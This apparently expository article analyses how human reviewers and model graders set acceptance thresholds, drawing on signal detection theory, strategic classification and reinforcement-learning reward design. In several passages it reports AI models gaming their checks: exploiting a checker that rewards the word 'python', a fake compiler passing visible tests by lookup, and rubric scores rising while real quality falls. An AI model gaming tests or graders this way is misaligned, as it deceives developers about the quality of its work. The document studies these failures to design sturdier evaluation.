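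Field studies of people who review AI-written code suggest, but don't establish, that reviewers become more lenient. Yu and colleagues reported a rise in approvals, and He and colleagues found a drop in human comments, but better code could explain both. Reviewers with a heavy load might also search less thoroughly, and we can't distinguish that from a lower standard by looking at approvals alone. In the laboratory studies, Caruso and colleagues found that time limits did not significantly affect the criterion shift, but they caution that tasks with tight deadlines often have simpler displays.

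### Model graders

A model grader's threshold can move even when its weights are fixed, if the developer changes something that seems unrelated to standards. Boredom doesn't affect it, and neither do earlier submissions unless someone puts them in the prompt.

Telling the model what to expect has a large effect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked small open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and added a sentence giving the share of AI texts. Changing that share from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion by 1.19 on average, and d' by only 0.14. In a third of the comparisons the criterion did not move at all, because the model was already giving nearly every text the same answer. Other changes to the prompt also acted mainly on the criterion:

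| Change to the prompt | Average shift in criterion | Average shift in d' |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts, 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the two possible answers | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Adding any sentence about the share | 0.42 | 0.13 |

In the most striking case, one model labelled 89% of short chat messages as AI-written when the answers were listed in one order, and none when the order was reversed. For comparison, lowering the threshold in the worked example by 1.19, from k = 1 to k = −0.19, would raise the false acceptance rate from 16% to 58%.

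Some movement in the threshold is reasonable, since a judge should answer "AI" more readily when most texts come from an AI. For an ideal judge, raising the share of AI texts from 20% to 80% adds ln 16 = 2.77 to the log-odds of that answer for every text. Base models moved by only 6 to 51% of this amount. After the training that turns a base model into an assistant, five of the six models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Wording also affected the size of the shift. In one trained model, naming the human share first cut it from 10.65 to 5.61.

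These models judged authorship, often no better than chance, and a grader with stronger evidence about quality might rely less on expectations set in the prompt. Still, a developer who writes "most of these submissions are correct" in a grading prompt could lower the threshold more than the facts justify.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affects both quantities. When Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the area under the ROC curve rose by between 0.071 and 0.146, and the criterion moved from about −2.88 to −1.40, so the models were less ready to treat their own answers as correct. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59% to 34% because a higher temperature also changes which answer the model gives.

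When a grader reads a finished output and replies with a single word, temperature can't change the work being graded. Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds of the two replies by T. At a temperature of 2, a 90% chance of "accept" becomes 75%, and a 10% chance becomes 25%. The verdicts become noisier, so the grader rejects more good work and accepts more bad work. If the grader reasons in writing before its verdict, temperature also changes the reasoning, as it changed the answers in Cacioli's experiment.

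Replacing the grader can also move the threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a particular tool in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much it would help. Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with size, but size did not determine the criterion. Two same-size releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so the second said yes much more readily than the first. A company that swapped one release for the other in a similar yes/no role could change its standards without meaning to.

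Part of a model's strictness may be a habit of answering "no". Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with reversed questions, such as whether using a tool would be a mistake. For four of them, a preference for the word "no" explained most of their apparent caution. Developers can run the same check on a grader by asking both "Is this acceptable?" and "Should this be rejected?"

Researchers can also move the criterion on purpose. Dong and colleagues altered the internal activations of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. On a separate benchmark, this raised the share of cases in which the model called a tool from 37% to 55%, lowered its criterion from +0.39 to −0.13, and reduced its accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

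### The loop between outputs and standards

Outputs and the evaluator's threshold could influence each other in a loop. As an optimizer learns what passes, more outputs land just above the threshold, obvious failures become rare, and the remaining good and bad outputs look more alike. The evaluator then compares each output with a different set of recent cases, so the threshold moves and the optimizer adapts to it. Researchers have measured several of these links separately, but the evidence described here doesn't follow the whole loop.

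| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Outputs cluster just above the threshold | Measured for exam scores and p-values. In trained models, the cluster may come from the base model |
| Obvious failures become rarer | Seen in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, where wrong programs began to pass evaluators' tests |
| Good and bad outputs become harder to tell apart | Measured in that experiment, and with the fixed judge of Kenton and colleagues |
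| The evaluator's threshold moves in response | Measured for dots, faces, research proposals and visual search. Inferred for AI outputs |
| The optimizer follows the new threshold | Seen in some experiments that changed the check deliberately. Inferred for gradual drift |

Whether the threshold rises or falls over repeated rounds depends on how the evaluator reacts. Suppose a reviewer accepts any change that is at most a fixed amount worse than the recent average. Quality then drifts downward only if that amount is larger than the producer's safety margin, which is how far above the threshold the producer aims. In the earlier model the margin is 1.66, so at a threshold of 5 the producer delivers work of quality 6.66. If the reviewer tolerates work 1 unit below average, the next threshold is 5.66, and it keeps rising by 0.66 a round until the producer gives up. If the reviewer tolerates 2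 units, the next threshold is 4.66, and both the threshold and the quality fall by 0.34 a round.

Real standards probably move less than that. In the dot experiments by Levari and colleagues, judgments shifted mainly for colours in the middle of the range, so participants' idea of blue did not simply move with the average. A rising threshold also doesn't necessarily raise true quality, because an optimizer may meet it with superficial polish.

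If reviewers become lenient because faults are rare, the leniency should partly correct itself. When quality falls, faults become common again, and reviewers should become more willing to report them. But this only happens if reviewers recognize the faults or hear about them later. Misleading outputs weaken the correction because reviewers go on believing that faults are rare.

A fixed model grader's threshold does not move, which breaks the feedback loop, but training can still exploit the grader's mistakes. The developer restores the loop by updating the grader using recent outputs, or by defining success relative to those outputs, as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated ratings.

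One way to interrupt the loop is to control what human reviewers see. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of search with frequent targets and feedback made people readier to report targets, and the change lasted into later periods when targets were rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest slipping cases with known answers into an expert's normal work and giving immediate feedback. For example, a code reviewer could get a few changes with planted bugs each week. This adds to the reviewer's workload, and Lyu and colleagues note that the effect of such occasional feedback is unknown.

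## Where should the threshold be set?

If producers don't adapt their work to the threshold, the best threshold depends only on how common good work is, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how well the evaluator tells good work from bad. If they do adapt, the threshold usually has to be higher, and sometimes no threshold works well. Better evidence about quality then helps more than a stricter standard. A graded score can also help, but only if the evaluator can rank the best work correctly.

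### When the outputs stay the same

Suppose a share p of all code changes is good. Accepting a bad change costs A, and rejecting a good one costs R. For a given apparent quality x, write g(x) and b(x) for the heights of the bell curves for good and bad changes. Accepting the changes that look this good costs (1 − p) b(x) A, and rejecting them costs p g(x) R. The reviewer should therefore accept when

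g(x)/b(x) > ((1 − p)/p) × (A/R).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common this impression is among good changes than among bad ones. Herley's scammer uses the same rule to decide whom to pursue. For normal curves of equal width, the best criterion is

k = d'/2 + (1/d') ln[((1 − p)/p) × (A/R)].

If good and bad changes are equally common and both mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the criterion lies midway between the curves. The table shows two other cases for a reviewer with d' = 2, where accepting a bad change is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one. In the last column, each false rejection counts as 1 and each false acceptance as 10.

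| Share of good changes | Best criterion | Bad changes accepted | Good changes rejected | Cost per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.05 | 15% | 17% | 301 |
| 50% | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 359 |

When half the changes are bad, this reviewer should reject more than half of the good ones. Using a criterion of 1.05 instead would more than double the loss, to 817. In both rows, the reviewer accepts a change if it has at least a 10/11 (91%) chance of being good. A reviewer who knows that most changes are good needs less evidence to reach that level.

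If 99% of changes are good, the best criterion drops to −0.15, so reviewers who become more lenient as faults become rare are adjusting in the right direction. Greater leniency is harmful if they weren't strict enough to begin with, given the harm a missed fault does.

### When producers respond

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people can see and adapt to. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can spend money or effort to change the features that Jury looks at. Jury wants its decisions to be right about Contestant's original features, so any change counts as gaming, not improvement.

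"Strategic Classification" uses school admissions as its motivating example. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school selected on it, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The evaluator should therefore choose a rule that works after people have responded to it. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, a method built this way beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

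*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that the best rule is always a threshold under the cost functions that Hardt and colleagues mainly study. It objects that these functions are unrealistic because they assume that, for any two sets of features, changing one into the other takes no effort in at least one direction. Translating a program between Python and Rust, for example, takes work in both directions.

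*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which people have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Passing is worth 1, each point added to a score costs one third, and people raise their scores only if the total cost is less than the gain. Anyone will therefore add up to two points to pass, but not three. The table extends the example to nearby thresholds.

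| Threshold | Unqualified scores that pass | Qualified scores that fail | Qualified scores that must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48, 49 | none | none |
| 51 | 49 | none | 50 |
| 52 | none | none | 50, 51 |
| 53 | none | 50 | 51, 52 |
| 54 | none | 50, 51 | 52, 53 |

A threshold of 52 restores perfect accuracy, but people who start at 50 and 51 must now spend effort to reach it, even though they already qualified. Braverman and Garg call this the "cost of strategy". In code review, it might be the time a careful contributor spends writing a longer description because bad changes now come with long descriptions too.

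If every score is equally common at first, bunching doesn't show whether the threshold is right. With a threshold of 50, people who started at 48, 49 and 50 all end up at 50. With a threshold of 52, people who started at 50, 51 and 52 all end up at 52. The pile is the same size both times, but two thirds of the people in the first one, those who started at 48 and 49, are unqualified. An evaluator who uses 52 and looks only at the final scores would see nobody at 50 or 51, and might wrongly conclude that lowering the threshold to 50 would be harmless.

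The example assumes that buying points never makes anyone better qualified. If people raised their scores by learning, those at 48 and 49 would be qualified by the time they reached the threshold of 50, and the evaluator would have no reason to raise it. An evaluator therefore needs to know how producers meet the threshold before deciding how high to set it.

### When raising the threshold fails

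If scores have a maximum, there may be no room to raise the threshold. In another example from Braverman and Garg, half the people score 1 and half score 2, only those who start at 2 are qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 uses up half the benefit of passing. A threshold of 1 accepts everyone, and so does a threshold of 2, because everyone at 1 moves up. Accepting everyone and rejecting everyone are each right for half the people. No fixed rule does better, but a rule that accepts some people at random can.

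On the 100-point scale, the threshold must rise as points become easier to gain. If gaining a point takes effort equal to one thirtieth of the value of passing, the threshold has to be 79, and everyone who starts between 50 and 78 must raise their scores to pass. If it takes less than one fifty-first, even a threshold of 100 won't keep out someone who starts at 49.

Raising the threshold also fails if unqualified people can fake points with less effort than qualified people. Suppose each point still takes a qualified person a third of a unit of effort, but takes an unqualified person only a tenth. A threshold of 52 then accepts unqualified people at seven scores, 43 to 49. A threshold of 59 keeps them all out but makes qualified people at seven scores, 50 to 56, give up. Any threshold in between also gets seven scores wrong, so moving it only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.

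The right threshold also depends on how much polish the producer can add. The producer who could add three units of polish delivered true quality of only 3.66 at a threshold of 5. Raising the threshold to 6.34 would bring true quality up to 5, because the producer would have no more polish to add. If polish were unlimited and easy to add, no threshold would help.

Producers may also give up, as people at 50 do in the table when the threshold reaches 53. A language model in training cannot give up, but it can have too few successes to learn from. If the quality of its outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 17% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one pass at a threshold of 2. At a threshold of 3, only 1% do, and GRPO learns almost nothing.

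### The best criterion for a training reward

A grader that supplies a training reward may need a different threshold from a reviewer who decides what to release. A false acceptance at release puts bad code into a product, whereas one in training gives the model a small push in the wrong direction that correct rewards can outweigh.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on

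J = correct acceptance rate − false acceptance rate.

If J is positive, bad outputs gradually disappear, and more mistakes only slow this down. If J is zero, the model doesn't learn, and if J is negative, bad outputs gradually replace the good ones. At a given mix of good and bad outputs, the speed of learning is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

For the grader with d' = 2, J is highest at the midpoint, k = 1, where it is 0.68. At k = 2.15, the best criterion for deciding what to release when half the work is bad, J is 0.42. If half the model's attempts are good, learning is about a quarter slower at the stricter criterion. If only a tenth are good, learning is about a tenth faster, because GRPO gives each reward more weight when rewards are rarer. In this calculation, a stricter criterion therefore slows learning little, if at all, as long as some good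 work still passes.

In experiments with a small coding model, Rad and colleagues held J at 0.3 and varied the kind of mistake the checker made. Accuracy reached 16.0% with only false rejections and 14.6% with only false acceptances. Runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also scored higher when false rejections were the more common mistake. The best test score was 0.896 with 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, and 0.878 with those rates swapped. But these runs used a single random seed, and the paper draws no general conclusion from such differences. *Checking the Checkers* lists the choice between avoiding false acceptances and maximizing J as an open disagreement.

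Real test suites seem to fit the theory when the model can't exploit their mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on tests that were too lenient but still separated right programs from wrong ones on average. Wrong programs that passed became rarer in one family and no more common in the other two.

The theory doesn't cover mistakes that a model can learn to trigger. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a faulty checker also rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. A checker can have a high J on the outputs a developer tests it on and still fail once the model learns to trigger its mistakes.

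### Better evidence instead of a stricter threshold

More time, better tools or extra tests can increase the evaluator's sensitivity. The table shows the cost per 1,000 changes at three levels of sensitivity, using the best criterion for each and the same ten-to-one cost ratio as before.

| Sensitivity | 90% of changes good | 50% of changes good |
|---|---|---|
| d' = 1 | 584 | 495 |
| d' = 2 | 301 | 359 |
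| d' = 3 | 127 | 174 |

When 90% of changes are good, moving from the midpoint to the best criterion reduces the loss by almost nothing for a reviewer with d' = 2, while raising d' to 3 reduces it by more than half. When half the changes are bad, moving the criterion matters a great deal, because the midpoint would give the d' = 2 reviewer a loss of 873. But a reviewer with d' = 1 can then do little better than reject everything, which gives a loss of 500.

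Checks differ greatly in how many faults they catch. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the public tests for programming problems flagged 82 to 91% of wrong answers. Checks on logic puzzles flagged 35 to 56%, and a language model used to verify answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9 to 13%. The model's rejections were rarely wrong, so its errors were mostly in accepting wrong answers.

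Tests that the optimizer hasn't seen can catch fakes that no threshold on the visible tests would. The fake compiler that looked up stored results failed every hidden test. On the visible tests, it scored at least as high as the real compiler from the same search, so any pass mark that rejected it would also have rejected the real one.

A more accurate grader doesn't always produce a much better model. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another verifier, which combined fixed rules with a model, added 2.3 points but took 26% more training time. Closing loopholes can be more efficient. In one study of tool-using agents, closing them cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

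Sensitivity can also decline as the work being evaluated changes. The same survey describes a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The developer therefore needs to measure sensitivity again on the trained model's outputs.

### Giving less weight to what people can fake

A decision doesn't have to be pass or fail. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study rules that respond gradually to a score, such as a scholarship that grows with a test result. Suppose the college wants the award to match a student's ability and sets

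award = β × score + constant.

Students raise their scores by preparing for the test, and they prepare more when β is larger. Some are also better at it than others, or have more help. In the simplest version, a student's score is ability + β × gaming skill. If the two traits are uncorrelated and both have a variance of 1, the average squared error in the award is

(1 − β)² + β⁴,

provided the constant corrects for the average amount of gaming. The first term is the error from giving real differences in ability too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

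| Rule | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust the score as if nobody gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate β until it fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best β in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Trusting the score fully is as bad as ignoring it. Repeated re-estimation does much better but still gives the score too much weight. Lowering β slightly from 0.68 immediately reduces gaming, and at first it makes almost no difference to how well the data are used.

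The college must also stick to the rule. Once students have responded to a β of 0.59, their scores are informative enough to justify a β of 0.74, so the college will be tempted to raise β. If it does, next year's students will prepare more. Frankel and Kartik expect colleges that compete for students to raise β anyway, because no single college has much effect on how students prepare.

The result depends on some students gaming more than others. If everyone gamed by the same amount, the college could subtract it, unless scores piled up at the top of the scale. The advice can also reverse if the college values the effort itself or wants to reward the skill that helps students prepare. When there are several sources of evidence, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on those easiest to manipulate. A code reviewer might give the model's own summary much less weight than the results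 of tests the model didn't write.

### Does a graded reward train better models?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, compares a pass/fail reward to two plateaus with a cliff between them. A graded reward slopes upward everywhere, so it can favour the better of two failures or the better of two passes. The guide considers pass/fail adequate when the task really has only two outcomes and the model already succeeds sometimes.

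Evidence that graded rewards generally work better than pass/fail rewards is mixed. Partial credit for overlapping words helped the small search model described earlier. But *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tested the same change on a three-billion-parameter model, with everything else fixed, and average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.2% with the graded reward and 48.0% with pass/fail.

Another option is to reward the model according to the probability that its answer is right. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built a grader that reads a solution and estimates this probability without seeing the reference answer. They asked the grader whether the solution was right, listing the two possible replies in both orders, and averaged the results. They then calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should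 be right.

With a perfectly calibrated grader, this reward would remove the prosecutor's advantage, just as sentencing defendants in proportion to their probability of guilt would. Such a grader also simplifies the final decision, because a reviewer who considers a wrong acceptance ten times as bad as a wrong rejection can accept anything that scores at least 0.91.

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and changed only the reward. The table shows the model's accuracy on 500 test problems. The "ordinary judge" used the same underlying model and calibration procedure, but took the probability from the judge's next word rather than from a specially trained output.

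| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated grader | 76.8% |
| Answer key (pass/fail) | 76.9% |

The calibrated grader did about as well as the answer key, which is useful for problems that have no key. It also stayed better calibrated during training than the ordinary judge, with an average error of 0.074 against 0.141. But its 1.3-point lead over that judge could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration produced a better model. Agnihotri and Kapoor also ran each reward only once, tested only mathematics, and used a grader about fifteen times the size of the model it trained.

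The grader was less well calibrated on difficult work. On problems that the model mostly failed, its average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Only 74% of the programs it initially scored above 0.9 were correct, because it read them without running them. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of correctness would be limited as a reward, because a careful repair and an ugly patch would both score close to 1 if they worked.

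### Errors at the top of the scale

A graded reward brings back over-optimization because the highest-scoring outputs influence training the most. As the KL penalty (β) weakens, the model concentrates on the outputs the grader scores highest, including those it overrates by mistake.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) derives the effect of such mistakes when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows the formula's results for three graders. One ranks all outputs correctly, one reverses the order within the worst half, and one reverses it within the best half. Each entry is the average share of the base model's outputs that the trained model's output beats.

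| Penalty β | All correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Errors among the worst outputs hardly matter. Errors among the best ones are barely visible at first, but as training gets stronger, they cause true quality to stop rising and then fall almost to where it started.

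A pass/fail reward avoids this problem by ignoring differences above the threshold. If it accepts the top half of scores, true quality approaches 75% with all three graders as β shrinks. That is well below what a graded score achieves with a correct grader, but above the graded score's peak of 63% with the grader that reverses the best half. Accepting only the top tenth of scores would give 95% with a correct grader and 55% with the grader that reverses the best half. Raising the threshold therefore helps only up to the point where the evaluator can no longer tell better work from worse.

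This could explain a result in *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained a model for empathetic conversation. Converting a reward model's continuous score into discrete rewards improved the results and delayed reward hacking. *Echo-N1* explains this slightly differently, arguing that discrete rewards match people's judgments more closely because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give a precise probability.

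The alternative to ignoring differences among the best answers is to measure them better. Zhang and colleagues improved a grader's written criteria by having a model compare pairs of answers and describe how they differed. The trained model won 33.5% of comparisons against a stronger model when the criteria came from one pair of good answers per prompt, 36.8% with one pair of excellent answers, and 39.7% with four varied pairs of excellent answers. Written criteria can still miss a great deal. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical model's score on the written criteria rose to 72% while a separate measure of quality peaked at 31% and then fell. One likely reason is that written criteria mostly reward including things, which accounted for 90% of the weight in the criteria that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined.

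## Does it help to randomize or hide the threshold?

Randomizing an acceptance threshold gives producers a reason to exceed it, but it doesn't help the evaluator tell real quality from polish. In the producer model, a higher fixed threshold gets the same quality as a randomized one and rejects less of the good work. Hiding the threshold works only until producers have seen enough decisions to infer it, and a language model gets a great many decisions during training. Unpredictable inspections have done well in field trials, although those trials varied where and when inspectors checked, not how strict they were.

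### A randomized threshold is a graded reward

Suppose an evaluator draws a new threshold T from a known distribution for every piece of work. Work of apparent quality x passes if T is no higher than x, so its chance of passing is

P(T ≤ x) = F(x),

where F is the cumulative distribution of the threshold. If passing earns a reward of 1, the average reward is also F(x). Averaged over draws, a randomized threshold is therefore a graded reward, and its shape is the distribution of the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, the average reward is x/10, a straight line. If the threshold is normally distributed, the average reward follows the same S-shaped curve that the producer faced when the evaluator misread quality.

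Choosing tests at random works the same way. If an evaluator runs one of ten tests, chosen at random, a program's average reward is the share of the ten it would pass. If the evaluator runs three and requires the program to pass all of them, a program that would pass nine of the ten earns 0.70 on average, and one that would pass five earns 0.08.

A randomized threshold is drawn only once for someone who submits a single piece of work, but it can be drawn millions of times in a training run. The training algorithm responds mainly to the average reward across those draws, so randomizing smooths the incentive without hiding it. Training can also adapt a model to a threshold that the model has no information about, because the rewards alone shape its behaviour.

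Randomizing the threshold smooths the incentive, which can favour better work. In the reweighting model, a fixed threshold of 2 doesn't change the relative frequencies of passing outputs. If the developer draws the threshold uniformly from 1 to 3, an output of quality 2 earns 0.5 on average and an output of quality 3 earns 1. With β = 0.168, training then multiplies the ratio of the better output's frequency to the other's by e^(0.5/0.168), or about 20. A careful repair would become more common relative to an ugly patch, provided that the grader can see the difference in quality.

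Randomizing the threshold can also help a model that rarely passes. In the earlier example, only 1% of groups of eight contained a pass at a threshold of 3. If the developer sets each group's threshold to 1 or 3 with equal probability, about 38% of groups contain both passes and failures, so GRPO can learn from them. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, its updates only approximate those from a graded reward.

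Like graded rewards, randomized thresholds also work poorly when the grader misjudges the best outputs. The highest possible threshold should therefore be the point above which the grader can no longer rank outputs, so that every output above it earns the full reward.

### How much noise is worth adding?

The table shows how outcomes in the producer model's base case (a prize of 10, a cost of 1 per unit of quality and a threshold of 5) change as the standard deviation s of the noise increases. It applies whether the noise comes from the evaluator or from a randomized threshold.

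| Noise s | Quality chosen | Pass rate | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 99% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 2.4 | 7.4 | 84% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 77% | 0.5 |
| 3.1 | 0 | 5% | 0.5 |

The safety margin grows from about 0.5 at s = 0.2 to a peak of 2.4 at s = 2.4. At first, as noise increases, the producer must go further above 5 to be reasonably sure of passing. Beyond the peak, each extra unit of quality adds so little to the chance of passing that the producer provides less. A little above s = 3, the producer does better by submitting worthless work and hoping for a low threshold, which succeeds 5% of the time.

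Raising a fixed threshold works better here than adding noise. With s = 0.2, a fixed threshold of 6.93 gets a quality of 7.42, the same as the best amount of noise, but the producer passes 99% of the time instead of 84% and makes 2.5 instead of 1.0. The evaluator can also raise the threshold to about 9.4, for a quality of 9.9, before the producer gives up.

That comparison assumes the evaluator knows what quality costs the producer. Noise has an advantage when producers differ. At the fixed threshold of 6.93, a producer with half the costs aims for 7.47, barely above the ordinary producer's 7.42. With s = 2.4 and a threshold centred on 5, the same producer aims for 8.72. The most able producers then have a reason to do noticeably better work, and the evaluator can tell who they are. Si and Zhou showed that this information disappears when everyone can aim precisely at the standard.

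### Making it pointless to fake a score

Randomness can also discourage people from raising their scores at all. Braverman and Garg want this because, in their model, a higher score never makes anyone better qualified. Let f(x) be the chance of acceptance at score x, and let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving from x to x′, as a share of the value of passing. Nobody gains by moving if

f(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′)

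for every pair of scores. In words, the chance of acceptance must rise no faster than the cost of faking.

In the example where every fixed rule was right only half the time, people were evenly split between scores of 1 and 2, and only those at 2 were qualified. Suppose the evaluator randomizes the threshold so that it is equally likely to be 1 or 2 for each person. The evaluator then accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1. Moving up would add 0.5 to the chance of acceptance but take 0.5 in effort, so everyone stays put. The evaluator is right about everyone at 2 and half the people at 1, which gives an accuracy of 0.75.

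The same method works on the 100-point scale, where gaining each point uses up a third of the value of passing. With a fixed threshold of 52, the evaluator made no mistakes, but with one person at each score, the qualified people at 50 and 51 waste a total equal to the value of one pass on reaching it. If the evaluator instead chooses 49, 50 or 51 with equal probability, the chance of acceptance rises by a third per point, so nobody raises their score. The evaluator then wrongly accepts the person at 49 a third of the time and wrongly rejects the person at 50 a third of the time, for an average of 2/3 of a mistake.

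The randomized rule is better if a mistake is as bad as wasting effort equal to the whole value of passing, which is how Braverman and Garg weigh the two. They prove that, if the effort required to fake satisfies a few natural conditions, at least one optimal rule gives nobody a reason to fake.

A randomized rule is hard to stick to. Once everyone in the two-score example has kept their original score, the evaluator can see exactly who is qualified and would be right every time by rejecting everyone with a score of 1. But if people expect that, those with a score of 1 will raise their scores, and accuracy will fall back to 0.5. Braverman and Garg prove that the evaluator is always tempted to abandon a randomized rule that is more accurate than every fixed rule. A developer who writes the random draw into a training program can avoid this temptation more easily than a human reviewer can. The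 law may also forbid treating applicants with identical records differently.

Repeated attempts also weaken the rule. If four evaluators each independently accept half of the people at 1, someone at 1 who applies to all four has a 94% chance of at least one acceptance. A coding agent can likewise resubmit a rejected change until the threshold drawn is low enough to accept it. The evaluator could prevent this by using the same randomly drawn threshold for every version of a change.

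Braverman and Garg suggest giving the evaluator noisier information instead of relying on a promise to randomize, because an evaluator who never sees an exact score can't be tempted to use it. In one of their examples, a fixed rule applied to noisy scores is more accurate than any fixed rule applied to exact scores, although without faking, noise could only reduce accuracy.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the argument to people with many features and evaluators with many possible rules. The best randomized rule can't be worse than the best fixed rule, because an evaluator who randomizes can always choose the same rule. They prove that it is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes some mistakes and there are at least two equally good fixed rules such that no single response can game both. They argue that this is plausible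 when the available information is redundant, because different rules can then rely on different parts of it.

For example, suppose a reviewer has two equally good checks, and faking the evidence for either takes effort worth 0.6 of the value of passing. If the reviewer always uses the same check, faking it is worthwhile, because 0.6 of effort gains 1. If the reviewer picks one check at random each time, faking only one raises the chance of passing by 0.5, and faking both takes 1.2 of effort. Neither is worthwhile, so the reviewer gets the deterrent effect of both checks while running only one. If faking each check takes only 0.4 of effort, however, faking both is worthwhile, even if the reviewer runs both checks every time. Varying the checks makes each exploit less valuable to learn, much as splitting victims among many scams hurts Herley's scammer.

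### Why the same slope discourages improvement

An evaluator who makes faking unprofitable may also make real improvement unprofitable. A unit of polish and a unit of true quality raise apparent quality equally, so they add the same amount to the chance of passing. In the earlier example, polish costs 0.5 per unit and true quality costs 1, so if the chance of passing rises too slowly with apparent quality to make polish worthwhile, true quality is an even worse investment.

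With a prize of 10, the chance of passing would have to rise by no more than 5 percentage points per unit. A normally distributed threshold centred on 5 meets this limit only if its standard deviation is at least about 8. At a standard deviation of 8, the producer would add neither polish nor quality, and 27% of empty submissions would pass.

A smaller amount of noise encourages both true quality and polish. If the producer can add up to three units of polish and s = 2.4, apparent quality is 7.42 and true quality is 4.42. True quality was 3.66 when s = 1, so the noise helps, but only by raising the total the producer aims for. Raising the fixed threshold by 0.76 would have the same effect.

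This is less of a problem when improvement is impossible or isn't the goal. Braverman and Garg's evaluator only wants to sort people by qualifications they already have, so they don't need to improve. A developer training a language model, however, wants the outputs to change. If the model can improve without effort, even a gentle slope in acceptance probability encourages improvement, but it also encourages polish that takes no effort.

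### When is it better to announce the checks?

Evaluators often can't check everything, so they must decide whether to reveal what they will check. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, shows that secrecy can make people comply less. In his main example, drivers who don't know where the police are either obey the law everywhere or speed everywhere, depending on how likely they are to be caught. If there are very few police, announcing their locations at least stops speeding there.

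The same reasoning applies to exams. Suppose a course has n topics, an exam asks about m of them, and learning a topic takes effort e. A student who can't answer a question loses P. If the questions are secret, the expected loss from skipping a topic is (m/n)P, so the student learns everything if e is lower than that and nothing if it is higher. If the teacher announces the questions, the student learns those m topics as long as e is less than P. Announcing them is therefore better when

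(m/n)P < e < P.

The table gives an example with 100 topics, ten questions and a loss of 50 for each question the student can't answer.

| Effort to learn a topic | Topics learned if questions are secret | Topics learned if questions are announced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

Partial disclosure can be better than full disclosure or none. In the middle row, the teacher could say that the ten questions will come from a list of 24 topics. Skipping one of those topics then has an expected loss of (10/24) × 50 = 20.8, just more than the effort of learning it, so the student learns all 24. Lazear points out that real tests follow this pattern. Young children often know exactly which ten words will be on Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject.

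As with the exam, an evaluator can check a coding agent with limited time on a random sample of the requirements in a specification. This encourages the agent to meet all of them only if the chance of failing a check and the consequences of failing justify the work. A model in training has no such effort to save, so even rare checks should push it toward meeting all the requirements, though perhaps slowly.

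Evaluators can also hide how much each part of the work counts. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that hiding the content of civil service exams would make candidates prepare for all of it. In the paper's model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for him. His employer wants both done but doesn't know which he finds easier. If the pay for each task is fixed in advance and proportional to measured results, no menu of contracts gets every type of worker to do both.

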